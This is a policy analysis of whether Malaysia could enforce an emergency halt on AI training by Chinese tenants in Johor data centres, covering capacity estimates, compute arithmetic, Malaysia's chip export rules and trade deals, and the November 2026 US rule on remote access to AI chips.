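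Chinese companies own some buildings outright. ZDATA has invested about 8 billion ringgit (nearly $2 billion) in an AI data centre at Gelang Patah in Johor, which was due to begin operating in March (Kamel, 2026, *ZDATA’s RM8 Billion Johor AI Data Centre Earns Malaysia’s First GreenRE Platinum*). Alibaba has four data centres in Malaysia, according to ServerNews. Where a site's owner and tenant are both Chinese, only Malaysia or China could order a halt.

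The US government might have more influence over colocation sites than their Singaporean or Malaysian addresses suggest. American private equity firms own four of the region's ten largest operators, and those four have 38 per cent of the top ten's capacity. An investment firm in New York could press an operator to cut off a tenant even if US law did not apply to the operator directly. But all four owners are considering a sale, so this influence may not last.

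Some evidence also suggests that operators will act without an order from their own government. ServerNews reports that Bridge removed Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of breaking US export controls, from its Malaysian data centres. But Bridge would lose its biggest customer if it removed ByteDance. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

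If an operator refused to halt, disconnecting its data centre from the grid would not stop the computing quickly. CNA's *Cheaper energy and water, abundant land make Johor a magnet* reports that Princeton Digital Group keeps 48 hours of diesel beneath its Johor site, so a training run that needed two more days could finish on the generators.

### How much of the capacity Chinese companies use

Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose who uses them. People in the industry estimate that about half of the 1.4 GW serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Garcia Herrero estimates that more than 45 per cent of Malaysian capacity is linked to China, but she counts known owners as well as known tenants, so her figure may include some space that Chinese companies do not use.

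The tenants of many buildings are unknown. Garcia Herrero puts the combined Chinese-linked share in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at 32 per cent, but it would be 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese.

Several industry and government sources cited by The Straits Times estimate that ByteDance alone leases about 90 per cent of the computing capacity in Johor. If Johor has 60 per cent of national capacity as well as 60 per cent of the sites, ByteDance would have 54 per cent of the national total, which is more than the estimated share of all Chinese companies together. The estimate would also leave only about 10 per cent of Johor's capacity for all other companies, including Alibaba and the American companies in the state. It looks high even if it covers only leased space and leaves out buildings that hyperscalers own.

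A source familiar with DayOne described a more mixed clientele. The source said that TikTok accounted for less than 40 per cent of the company's 2.3 GW of customer bookings, and that four of DayOne's five largest customers were from outside Asia, including the American cloud company Oracle. DayOne had recently put its plans for a stock-market listing on hold, so people close to it had a reason to play down its dependence on a Chinese customer. Even so, 40 per cent of 2.3 GW is 920 MW, more than half of the data-centre capacity now running in Malaysia. Much of that 920 MW must be for buildings that are not yet open. DigiTimes similarly expected ByteDance's planned capacity around Johor Bahru and Kulai to reach 960 MW by 2027.

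The tenant named on a lease is not always the company using the machines. Oracle, for example, rents computing power to its own customers. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the Chinese technology company Tencent obtained access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in December 2025 through a Japanese cloud provider. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business below 49 per cent of the services they sell. That limits the Chinese share at a partner such as YTL, but a company that only rents out floor space may not be a partner, in which case these requirements would not apply to it.

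### Ordinary processors and AI chips

A data centre's electricity use does not show how many AI chips it contains. Most computing runs on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips also found in laptops. Training a large model requires graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do many calculations at once. The source familiar with DayOne said that TikTok uses DayOne's halls for CPUs. This is plausible, because a video service with hundreds of millions of users needs many ordinary servers.

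But ByteDance also rents AI chips in the region. In addition to the training that the Financial Times reported, DigiTimes describes a company, Aolani, that buys Nvidia hardware for a data centre in Malaysia and rents the computing power to ByteDance. According to Natixis, lenders weighing the new US rule recently froze a $480 million loan for Nvidia hardware that ByteDance uses. So the DayOne source's description may be accurate for DayOne but not for ByteDance's other providers.

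In a halt, a government that shut down every ByteDance hall in Johor would take part of TikTok offline, perhaps for tens of millions of people, and might stop little AI training. It would do better to find the halls with GPUs. Operators would know which halls those were, because GPUs use far more power per rack than ordinary servers and often need liquid cooling.

### China's rented computing power

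The best-known estimate of China's remote access to computing power comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter limits on such access. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which draws on a South China Morning Post report, IFP estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, out of a Chinese total of 4.6 million. IFP projected that remote access would grow to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027.

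By those figures, the rented share is about 22 per cent now and will be 32 per cent at the end of next year. Garcia Herrero gives 23 and 32 per cent, and adds that two-thirds of China's overseas rentals are in South-East Asia. iG, a Brazilian news site, gives 24 and 31 per cent and puts the South-East Asian share at three-quarters, but its numbers deserve less trust because the article also wrongly names Alibaba as the owner of TikTok.

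The figure for South-East Asia is about 670,000 H100-equivalents. The projection for 2027 dates from October, before the US rule on renting chips, and may now be too high.

Neither the rented amount nor the total is well established. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from the work that Chinese AI companies do, and a colleague's count of chips gave 2.7 million. Both estimates are earlier than IFP's, so growth explains part of the gap. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) looked at supply and found that about 9 million H100-equivalents of American chips were commercially available to rent. Chinese companies cannot be renting more than that, but this upper limit is too high to narrow the estimates much.

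If IFP is roughly right, most of China's computing power would remain in China whatever Malaysia did. In a halt that only the United States observed, evicting every Chinese tenant from South-East Asia would remove about 15 per cent of the Chinese total.

The rented chips could matter more in a joint halt. By IFP's figures, they add about 28 per cent to China's domestic computing power, well short of the doubling in Gan's example. But they could add a far larger percentage to whatever computing power China managed to hide from inspectors at home, and nobody outside China knows how much that is.

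### What the machines could do in 90 days

A rough calculation shows how much AI training Malaysia could support if Chinese tenants carried on during a halt. It uses the national figure because there is no good one for Johor, so it overstates Johor's share.

Half of 1.4 GW is 700 MW, which could power 500,000 H100-equivalents if all of it feeds AI chips and each H100-equivalent needs 1.4 kilowatts. The chip itself draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. xAI's Colossus in Memphis had a similar ratio in early 2025, with 200,000 AI chips and a power requirement of 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

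An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format most often used for training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations.

If only a tenth of the power feeds AI chips and the rest runs ordinary servers, every result is a tenth as large. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that training Grok 4, a leading model xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

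| Share of the 700 MW that feeds AI chips | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 500,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | About three times as many |
| One-tenth | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | About a third as many |

In the high case, Chinese tenants could do enough computation during a three-month halt to train three models the size of Grok 4. In the low case, training one would take them more than nine months. Six weeks is a more likely length for an emergency halt. In that time, they could do the computation for about one and a half such models in the high case and about a seventh of one in the low case. Developers have probably used more computing power for their largest models since Grok 4, so tenants would not necessarily be able to train a system at today's frontier in either case.

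IFP estimates that Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100-equivalents in South-East Asia, which suggests a figure in the upper part of the range. If half of these were in Malaysia, a guess based on its lead in the region, they could perform about 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, about twice the compute used to train Grok 4. They would also need about two-thirds of the 700 MW, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ByteDance mostly uses its space for ordinary servers. Either IFP's figure is too high for Malaysia or the claim is true of only some buildings.

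The high case is an upper bound only if its assumptions hold. It counts all 1.4 GW as power in use, although Malaysian data centres drew only 55 per cent of their approved capacity in 2025. But it also assumes chips no more efficient than the H100, while Chinese tenants have access to newer ones such as the B200, which does about 60 per cent more computation for the same electricity. The two corrections would roughly cancel out. A larger error could come from the estimate that Chinese companies use half the capacity, which is based on what people in the industry told reporters.

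How much the range matters depends on what the halt forbids. Even the 50,000 chips in the low estimate could reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in about 14 hours. Under a rule that strict, Malaysia would have to supervise its Chinese tenants whichever estimate was right. If the halt covered only models well beyond the present frontier, Malaysia would pose a serious problem only if the number of chips were towards the high end of the range and one developer could use most of them together.

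### Why the chips may not work as one cluster

During training, chips have to exchange results every few seconds, so half a million chips spread across Malaysia are not equivalent to one machine with half a million chips. A tenant with 2,000 chips in each of ten buildings would need special software and good links between the buildings to use them all in one training run. Scher and Thiergart expect splitting runs between sites to become more practical.

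The chips also have different users. Alibaba and ByteDance compete with each other, and each would have to take capacity away from its own customers to lend it to the other. This obstacle is smaller if ByteDance really does lease most of Johor's capacity, because its management alone could then decide to combine those machines. Even within one company, though, many chips are busy answering users' questions. ByteDance could move some of them to training, but its chatbot would then slow down or stop working.

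Distance from China probably doesn't prevent Chinese companies from training models in Johor. ChinaTalk published an argument that network delays would keep these companies from using rented chips abroad for large-scale training. A reader objected that the delay should not hinder training, and that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad were a bigger barrier. The reader seems to be right about the delay, because an engineer in Beijing who starts a training run in Johor sends instructions and receives progress reports, while the heavy traffic stays inside the data centre. The Financial Times' report that Alibaba and ByteDance already train models in the region also supports this.

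A Malaysian official enforcing a halt order could concentrate on the largest groups of connected GPUs and leave most of the country's servers alone. Johor has 19 operating data centres, few enough to visit in a week, but the official would still have to rely on the tenants to tell them what the GPUs were computing.

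## Malaysia's dealings with Washington and Beijing over AI chips before November 2026

The United States was pressing Malaysia over AI chips well before the rule of November 2026. From May 2025 the arguments were about who supplied the chips and whether they were re-exported. A halt would be about what Chinese tenants compute in Johor, which was not yet at issue.

### The Huawei announcement of May 2025

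On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched what she called the country's strategic AI infrastructure. Her prepared remarks described Malaysia as the first country to run servers "at national scale" with Ascend chips, the Chinese company Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's. It would have 3,000 units by 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack* reports that the system she launched that day was run by a private Malaysian firm, Skyvast Cloud, on only eight Ascend chips and hosted a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

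The US Commerce Department had warned companies about Ascend chips days earlier. David Sacks, then Trump's top AI adviser, responded to Teo's speech by suggesting that the administration had eased older limits on American chip exports "just in time" to counter China (Malay Mail, 2025). Within a day, Malaysian officials withdrew Teo's remarks without giving a reason. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, which is hard to reconcile with the eight in Teo's speech unless Skyvast obtained them some other way.

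The government denied involvement in the project but does not seem to have stopped it. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) called it a private initiative that was not part of any national programme or agreement between governments, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). The Vibes reports that the ministry also reaffirmed Malaysia's "sovereign right" to make policy in its own interest.

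Malaysia gave up little by retreating. If a "unit" was a single chip, the whole plan came to less computing power than 3,000 H100s, while the low estimate for Chinese tenants in Malaysia is 50,000. Standing by the announcement could have endangered the supply of Nvidia chips to the rest of the industry. The episode is some evidence against the fear that American pressure drives host countries to Huawei, at least while they can still buy from Nvidia.

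### The permit rule of July 2025

In early July 2025, the press reported that the US had drafted a rule to restrict sales of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand, because US officials suspected that some were going on to China. On 14 July, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) issued *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), which immediately required a permit for every high-performance US AI chip leaving Malaysia, including chips only passing through.

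The ministry relied on an existing law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which Malaysia passed to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Act lists goods that need a permit to leave the country. AI chips were not on the list, but section 12 is a catch-all for unlisted goods. Anyone who wants to send such goods abroad must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that somebody will misuse the goods or use them for a "restricted activity". MITI said the rule was meant to close gaps while it reviewed whether to add AI chips to the list.

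The press statement and the legal directive behind it differ in scope. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the directive is broader because it applies to sufficiently powerful chips from any country. But the directive is also far narrower in another way, because the Act defines a restricted activity as one that supports weapons of mass destruction, or a transaction with people engaged in such work. On a plain reading, an exporter who believed that a Chinese buyer wanted the chips for a chatbot would not have to notify anyone. The firm thought MITI might still insist on notice in every case, but could not be sure.

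An exporter who must notify sends an assessment form to the ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat, which decides whether the shipment needs a permit. A company that deliberately skips this step faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, or nearly $5 million. That is roughly what 160 H100s cost in 2025, so a large smuggling operation could treat it as a business expense. Individuals face up to ten years in prison, which is probably the better deterrent.

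| Activity | Does the July 2025 rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Sending AI chips abroad, suspecting a link to weapons of mass destruction | Yes, with 30 days' notice |
| Sending them abroad with no such suspicion | Yes by MITI's statement, no on a plain reading of the directive |
| Importing AI chips | No |
| Moving them between data centres inside Malaysia | No |
| Renting them to a foreign company over a network | No |

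The last row matters most in a halt. A Chinese company that trains a model in Johor exports no chips, and training a language model is not by itself weapons work, so the rule would not stop it. The rule would help if Malaysia joined a halt and some owners tried to ship their machines to a country outside it. The ministry could use the 30-day notice period to stop them, provided they declared the shipment.

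### Finding a training run without a register

In mid-November 2026, Malaysia still did not require data centres to name their end users or require a licence to import AI chips, according to The Straits Times. MITI was then checking with customs whether chips that had entered the country had since left, which suggests that it had no running record of where they were.

If Washington asked Malaysia to stop every training run above some limit by the end of the week, operators could probably identify the halls with large groups of AI chips within a day of being ordered to. Finding out who uses each hall would take longer, because the tenants on the leases may have customers of their own. The ministry would have to trace those customers before it could ask them what they were running on the chips.

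Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have governments register clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more on the first day. Malaysia's own records were not sufficient for this, so it would have had to collect the data during the emergency from companies that had a commercial reason to answer slowly.

Nvidia might know more about some tenants than the Malaysian government does, because it collects information on its cloud partners' customers. The US government could ask Nvidia for this information and give Malaysia a list of suspect data halls. But even friendly governments don't always give each other such help. Singapore's authorities complained in November 2026 that they had "received limited information or assistance" from US authorities in a 2025 investigation of alleged chip smuggling.

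Without that help, the government could shut every hall that has AI chips and let tenants apply to restart, or it could accept what tenants told it. Shutting every hall would be quicker and much safer for a halt, but a minister would be unlikely to do it because of a phone call from Washington.

### The trade agreement of October 2025

Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia signed mainly to limit American tariffs. The United States is its largest export market and bought goods worth 199 billion ringgit in 2024, according to MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). The agreement kept the tariff on most of those goods at 19 per cent, and MITI warned that it would otherwise be 24 per cent or more.

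In return, Malaysia accepted two articles on economic security, which appear in full on MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* page. Article 5.1 applies when the United States restricts imports from a third country to protect its own economic or national security and notifies Malaysia. Malaysia must then adopt "a measure with equivalent restrictive effect", or agree a timetable with Washington, to address a shared concern. A halt would not trigger this article, because an order to stop computing is not an import restriction.

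In Article 5.2, Malaysia promised to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not "backfill" them by supplying what American companies no longer may. If Washington wrote a halt as an export control, for example by forbidding anyone to use American chips for training above a stated level, it would have a strong argument that this article required Malaysia to follow. Malaysia could reply that it had promised to act only through its "domestic regulatory process", and perhaps that "in force" meant only the controls of October 2025. In return for Malaysia's cooperation, the United States may take that cooperation into account when it administers its own export controls.

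Critics in Malaysia focused on Article 5.1 of the US trade pact. Azmin Ali, a former trade minister now in opposition, called it the "most damaging clause" and said it would force Malaysia to take Washington's side in its conflicts (The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*). Tengku Zafrul, then trade minister, replied that Azmin had left out the words about shared concerns (The Vibes' *Tengku Zafrul rebuts Azmin’s claim that trade pact undermines national sovereignty*). Those words matter, but Article 5.1 does not specify who decides whether a concern is shared. Zafrul conceded before leaving office that the deal was lopsided, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*.

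In its published answers, MITI plays down both articles. It describes Article 5.2 as "merely" a promise to cooperate on sensitive technology, subject to Malaysian law, and does not mention the promise to align with American controls. After explaining the agreement to voters this way, the government would find it awkward to cite Article 5.2 as its reason for evicting tenants.

Malaysia has not had to, because the agreement never took effect. It was due to do so 60 days after both governments had completed their domestic procedures and exchanged written notices. Malay Mail's *Malaysia-US trade pact to take effect only after exchange of ratification notices* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Anwar still wanted clear written assurances from Washington. On 20 February the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, and Malaysia lost its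 main reason to ratify. Johari Ghani, who had succeeded Zafrul, said on 15 March that the agreement was "not on hold" but "null and void" (Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026)).

That was less final than it sounded. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, noted a few days later that neither government had given written notice of termination. By July Johari was promising to consult members of parliament before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026), so he evidently still considered ratification possible. In late November, when Washington was proposing new tariffs under a different law, he demanded the old ceiling, telling the Americans "You promised us a 19% tariff rate", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*.

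The United States also expects Malaysia to meet the terms of the unratified agreement. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* reports that Washington may raise the proposed tariff to as much as 25 per cent if it finds Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. As of late November 2026, Malaysia had no treaty duty to follow American export controls but had a large financial reason to look cooperative until Washington set the final rate in early 2027.

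### Ties with China and Anwar's statements on AI

China has been Malaysia's largest trading partner since 2009. Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Kuala Lumpur in April 2025, a month before the Huawei announcement, and the two governments exchanged 31 agreements and memoranda. In October 2025, the South-East Asian countries signed an upgraded free trade agreement with China in Kuala Lumpur, two days after Trump and Anwar signed their agreement there. Malaysia is also a partner country of BRICS. Chinese investment extends well beyond data centres. Johari made his demand about the 19 per cent at a ceremony for a Malaysian assembly plant of the Chinese carmaker BYD.

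Anwar's public remarks on AI between July and September 2026 were mostly about not falling behind. In late July he said that Malaysia should master the technology fully and not reject it merely out of worry about its risks (Mohd. Husni Mohd. Noor, *Malaysia perlu kuasai AI, bukan takutkan risikonya*, 2026). In September, after attending the BRICS summit in New Delhi, he told an audience of Muslim scholars in Kerala, "Without understanding artificial intelligence, we will be colonized" (Yeni Şafak, *Malaysian premier warns of AI 'colonization' risk for Muslims*).

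He sounded more cautious later that month at a digital trade fair in Hangzhou, China. Tamil Murasu, a Singaporean newspaper, reported on 24 September that he urged countries to use AI responsibly and warned that it would otherwise become a danger to them. But he also said Malaysia wanted AI to raise output, help small businesses compete and move industries into more valuable work. This was ten days after Beijing dismissed the American calls to slow down.

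None of these remarks is about a halt, and it is unclear whether any Malaysian official has discussed one in public. Anwar says that people must control AI, so he could support a halt without contradicting himself, especially if China and other BRICS members had joined it. If the United States acted alone, he could just as easily describe the halt as a rich country's attempt to keep the technology from everyone else. His remarks to a trade fair in China or a religious gathering in India are also weak evidence of what he would do under pressure.

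### Accommodation, or the least that keeps both customers

This record can be read as steady accommodation of Washington. Malaysia dropped the Huawei announcement within a day, controlled chip exports eight weeks later, and within another fifteen weeks signed an agreement in which it promised to align with American export controls. It never took China's side in a dispute over chips. On this reading, import licences and customer lists were missing because the industry was young and the ministry overstretched, and Malaysia would have produced them if Washington had firmly asked.

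The other reading, that Malaysia did the least that would keep both customers, fits the details better. Officials disowned the Huawei system but apparently let the company that ran it carry on. The permit rule addressed the smuggling that angered Washington but did not stop the renting that Chinese companies valued. The trade agreement was the largest concession, and Malaysia did not ratify it in the four months before the Supreme Court ruling. Over the same period, Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training models in the region. More than a year after the permit rule, the government still did not ask data centres who their users were.

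Under both readings, Malaysia would quickly issue a statement, restrict exports or promise to investigate when it would lose little by doing so. The readings differ on what it would do if a request meant losing a large Chinese customer, and it had not faced such a request before November 2026. Malaysia had not defied anyone by hosting Chinese tenants, since American rules still generally allowed such rentals.

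## The US rule of November 2026 on renting AI chips to Chinese firms, and Malaysia's response

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, released a rule limiting how data centres outside the United States may rent advanced American chips to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, and Malaysia could lose a large Chinese customer because of it. This is the closest case to what a halt would require of Malaysia, because a foreign government wanted data centres in Malaysia to stop serving some of their customers.

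BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned days earlier amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed International, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A bill in Congress to restrict remote access had passed only the House.

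### Two licence requirements

The rule contains two separate licence requirements, and American-owned companies are exempt from only one of them.

The first requires anyone who sends advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil to get a licence from BIS, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal. India is not on the list. Shipments to a recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on the products, quantities and companies involved.

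The second requirement applies in every country outside the United States and depends on who uses the chips. It concerns use by companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to such companies. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that this requirement has no exemption for American operators. An American hyperscaler in Johor that rented that much computing power to ByteDance would need a licence, just as a Malaysian company would.

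| | Licence for five countries | Worldwide control on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Sending advanced chips to a listed country, or passing them to a new user there | Giving covered companies more than 12 million TPP |
| American-owned recipients | Exempt, with monthly reports | Not exempt |
| Chips already installed | Not affected while the user and the use stay the same | Affected if the use changes; existing services have 90 days to get a licence |
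| How BIS decides | Case by case | Case by case |

The worldwide control does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in US data centres, because those chips have not been exported, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes. If Chinese tenants moved from Johor to Virginia as a result, a later US halt order could apply to them directly.

### How much computing power the threshold allows

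TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. For an H100 this comes to 15,832, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

These would fit in 95 standard servers and need about one megawatt, including cooling. Just 334 of the newer B200 chips would be enough to pass the threshold. Even the low estimate for Chinese tenants in Malaysia, 50,000 H100-equivalents, is 66 times the threshold.

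The threshold applies to the combined total for all covered companies at a data centre, so an operator cannot stay below it by dividing its chips among many Chinese customers. The total also includes any "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share work over a network as if they were one. A company could still rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected buildings, but it could not use them together for one training run.

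At the efficiency assumed earlier for Johor, 758 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is around 1/200 of the operations used to train Grok 4, but more than twice the limit on a single training run in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The threshold would therefore keep a Chinese company far short of frontier-scale training, but would still allow runs that a very strict halt would forbid.

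Before selling to a foreign data centre, a supplier must obtain information about the centre's customers and about who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the limit also covers intermediaries from third countries that train models for a Chinese company. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent reportedly obtained through a Japanese cloud provider are about 45 times the threshold.

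These checks could produce much of the tenant information that Malaysia has never collected, but it would go to Nvidia, server makers and, on request, BIS.

### The exception for recommender systems

The worldwide licence requirement does not apply if a data centre provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports this to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to rank or suggest products and content. Any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify for the exemption.

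TikTok's video recommendation system seems a natural candidate for the exception. TikTok's ordinary servers don't need it, because the rule covers only advanced AI chips and the equipment that contains them. A hall of GPUs would qualify if ByteDance used it only to recommend videos. It would no longer qualify if ByteDance also used the GPUs to run its chatbot, or to train a language model at night when fewer people were watching.

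The exception is the only part of the worldwide control that depends on what the chips compute, which would also be the central question in a halt. The rest depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets. The supplier has to describe the chips' use in a report, and an operator that only provides space and electricity would have difficulty checking it. Because the exception requires exclusive use, inspectors could at least ask for dedicated machines and look for language models on them. But finding none during an inspection would not show what the same chips ran on other days.

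### Existing tenants and the February deadline

A data centre that provided a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not define "significant", but 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

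An operator that keeps an existing tenant without a licence would certainly put its future chip supply at risk. It is less clear whether it would also be breaking the law, because, as WilmerHale points out, BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. For a new Chinese customer, the rule counts starting to use installed chips for rentals above the threshold as a transfer, so the owner needs permission even if the chips are not moved.

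BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this always covered data centres in which a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Lawyers had reason to read the rule differently, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past rentals contestable.

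Nvidia proposed a 49 per cent cap on Chinese business to data-centre operators earlier in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The cap would keep an operator from being caught by the test in future, but it would not protect one that had already rented most of its chips to a single Chinese company.

If BIS's reading holds up in court, an operator that tells the Malaysian government who has been using its chips may be admitting to a breach of American law. In a halt, officials would need that information within hours, but a company that feared penalties for its conduct over the past three years would consult its lawyers before answering. An amnesty for any violations the records revealed might therefore be among the most useful things Washington could offer.

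### Threats and rewards for the host government

The rule binds companies, but it also gives host governments reasons to cooperate. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions and additions to the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Import restrictions would be the greater danger to Malaysia, which was already arguing with Washington over tariffs.

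National Law Review (2026) reports that when BIS reviews applications to export chips to any of the five countries, it will consider how effective that country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. Malaysia never ratified its promise to align with American export controls, but Washington can still reward or punish its behaviour by granting or refusing licences for individual chip shipments.

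The rule's legal basis may be its weakest part. BIS had supported the bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and then issued the rule without them. A court could decide that BIS may control what happens to a chip but not the service of renting it out. A US halt order aimed at American chips in Malaysian-owned data centres would probably depend on the same disputed authority, unless Congress passed a law first. A company could comply for months while a case went through the courts, or it could ask a judge to suspend the order on the first day, which could delay the halt in an emergency.

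### Malaysia's response in November

The Malaysian government was already dealing with Megaspeed when the rule came out. The United States had been investigating since 2024 whether the company diverted AI chips to China. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), the New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. On 20 November YTL Power denied that its sites had helped pass Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and called such reports "completely untrue". It said it supplies customers only with space, electricity, cooling and network links, and complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls.

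Alibaba also had a financial link to Megaspeed. Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiaries, provided financing through Speedmatrix, which pledged its computing equipment as collateral. The loan does not prove that anyone diverted chips. Malaysia's permit rule of 2025 was of limited use because it covers chips leaving the country, and a Chinese company could use chips in Johor remotely.

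On 10 November the Malaysian government said there was no credible evidence against Speedmatrix. Two days later Johari Ghani, the trade minister, announced that the law would require data centres to disclose their electricity consumption and how many GPUs they import. On 13 November his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, so the government had evidently not finished investigating when it made its statement on 10 November.

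After the rule came out on 16 November, the economy minister, Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, said that the controversies around Nvidia would not change Malaysia's commitment to expanding its chip and AI industries. By 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, the government had gone from defending a local company to supporting an American restriction in eight days, and was telling data-centre operators to comply or not operate in Malaysia.

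On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Malaysia's trade ministry said the same day that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, the government's investment agency, would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies. The ministry also corrected the US list, which had placed three of the companies in Malaysia. One of the three, PT Megaspeed International, is Indonesian and, according to the ministry, had no data-centre business in Malaysia.

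Malaysia's advice goes further than the Entity List, which restricts the supply of controlled goods, because it also asks operators to withhold floor space and services. Malaysia based the request on the American decision and did not wait for a Malaysian finding against the companies. But the request was only advice. In the statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, the ministry threatened action only against parties "found to have contravened any laws", so an operator that ignored the advice would face a greater risk of penalties from the US than from Malaysia.

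Malaysia also lost little by cutting off Megaspeed. Bridge Data Centres had reportedly already removed the company from its Malaysian sites, and six of the seven listed companies are or have been part of the Megaspeed group or its parent. The seventh is Alibaba's financing subsidiary. Alibaba itself and ByteDance were not listed, so operators could follow the advice without giving up their biggest Chinese customers.

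The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, made the strongest public commitment. He told Bloomberg on 25 November that "we will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country sets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He added that the trade ministry was in talks with the Americans and expected to find common ground. It is hard to infer from this how Malaysia would respond to a halt, because he was reassuring investors about rules on buying and using Nvidia chips, which Malaysia can't get elsewhere. Malaysia was also still discussing how the US rule would work, so it had not yet had to decide whether to enforce a version it disliked.

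### New disclosure rules

Malaysia was slower to act on the rule's main target, the large Chinese tenants. In a written reply after the rule took effect, Johari said his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their China-based customers. He told operators that the rule was in force, but the ministry had not issued an official notice because it was still asking Washington for clarification, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The request was reasonable, since BIS had not defined "significant", but operators had only 90 days, and collecting information from dozens of companies takes time.

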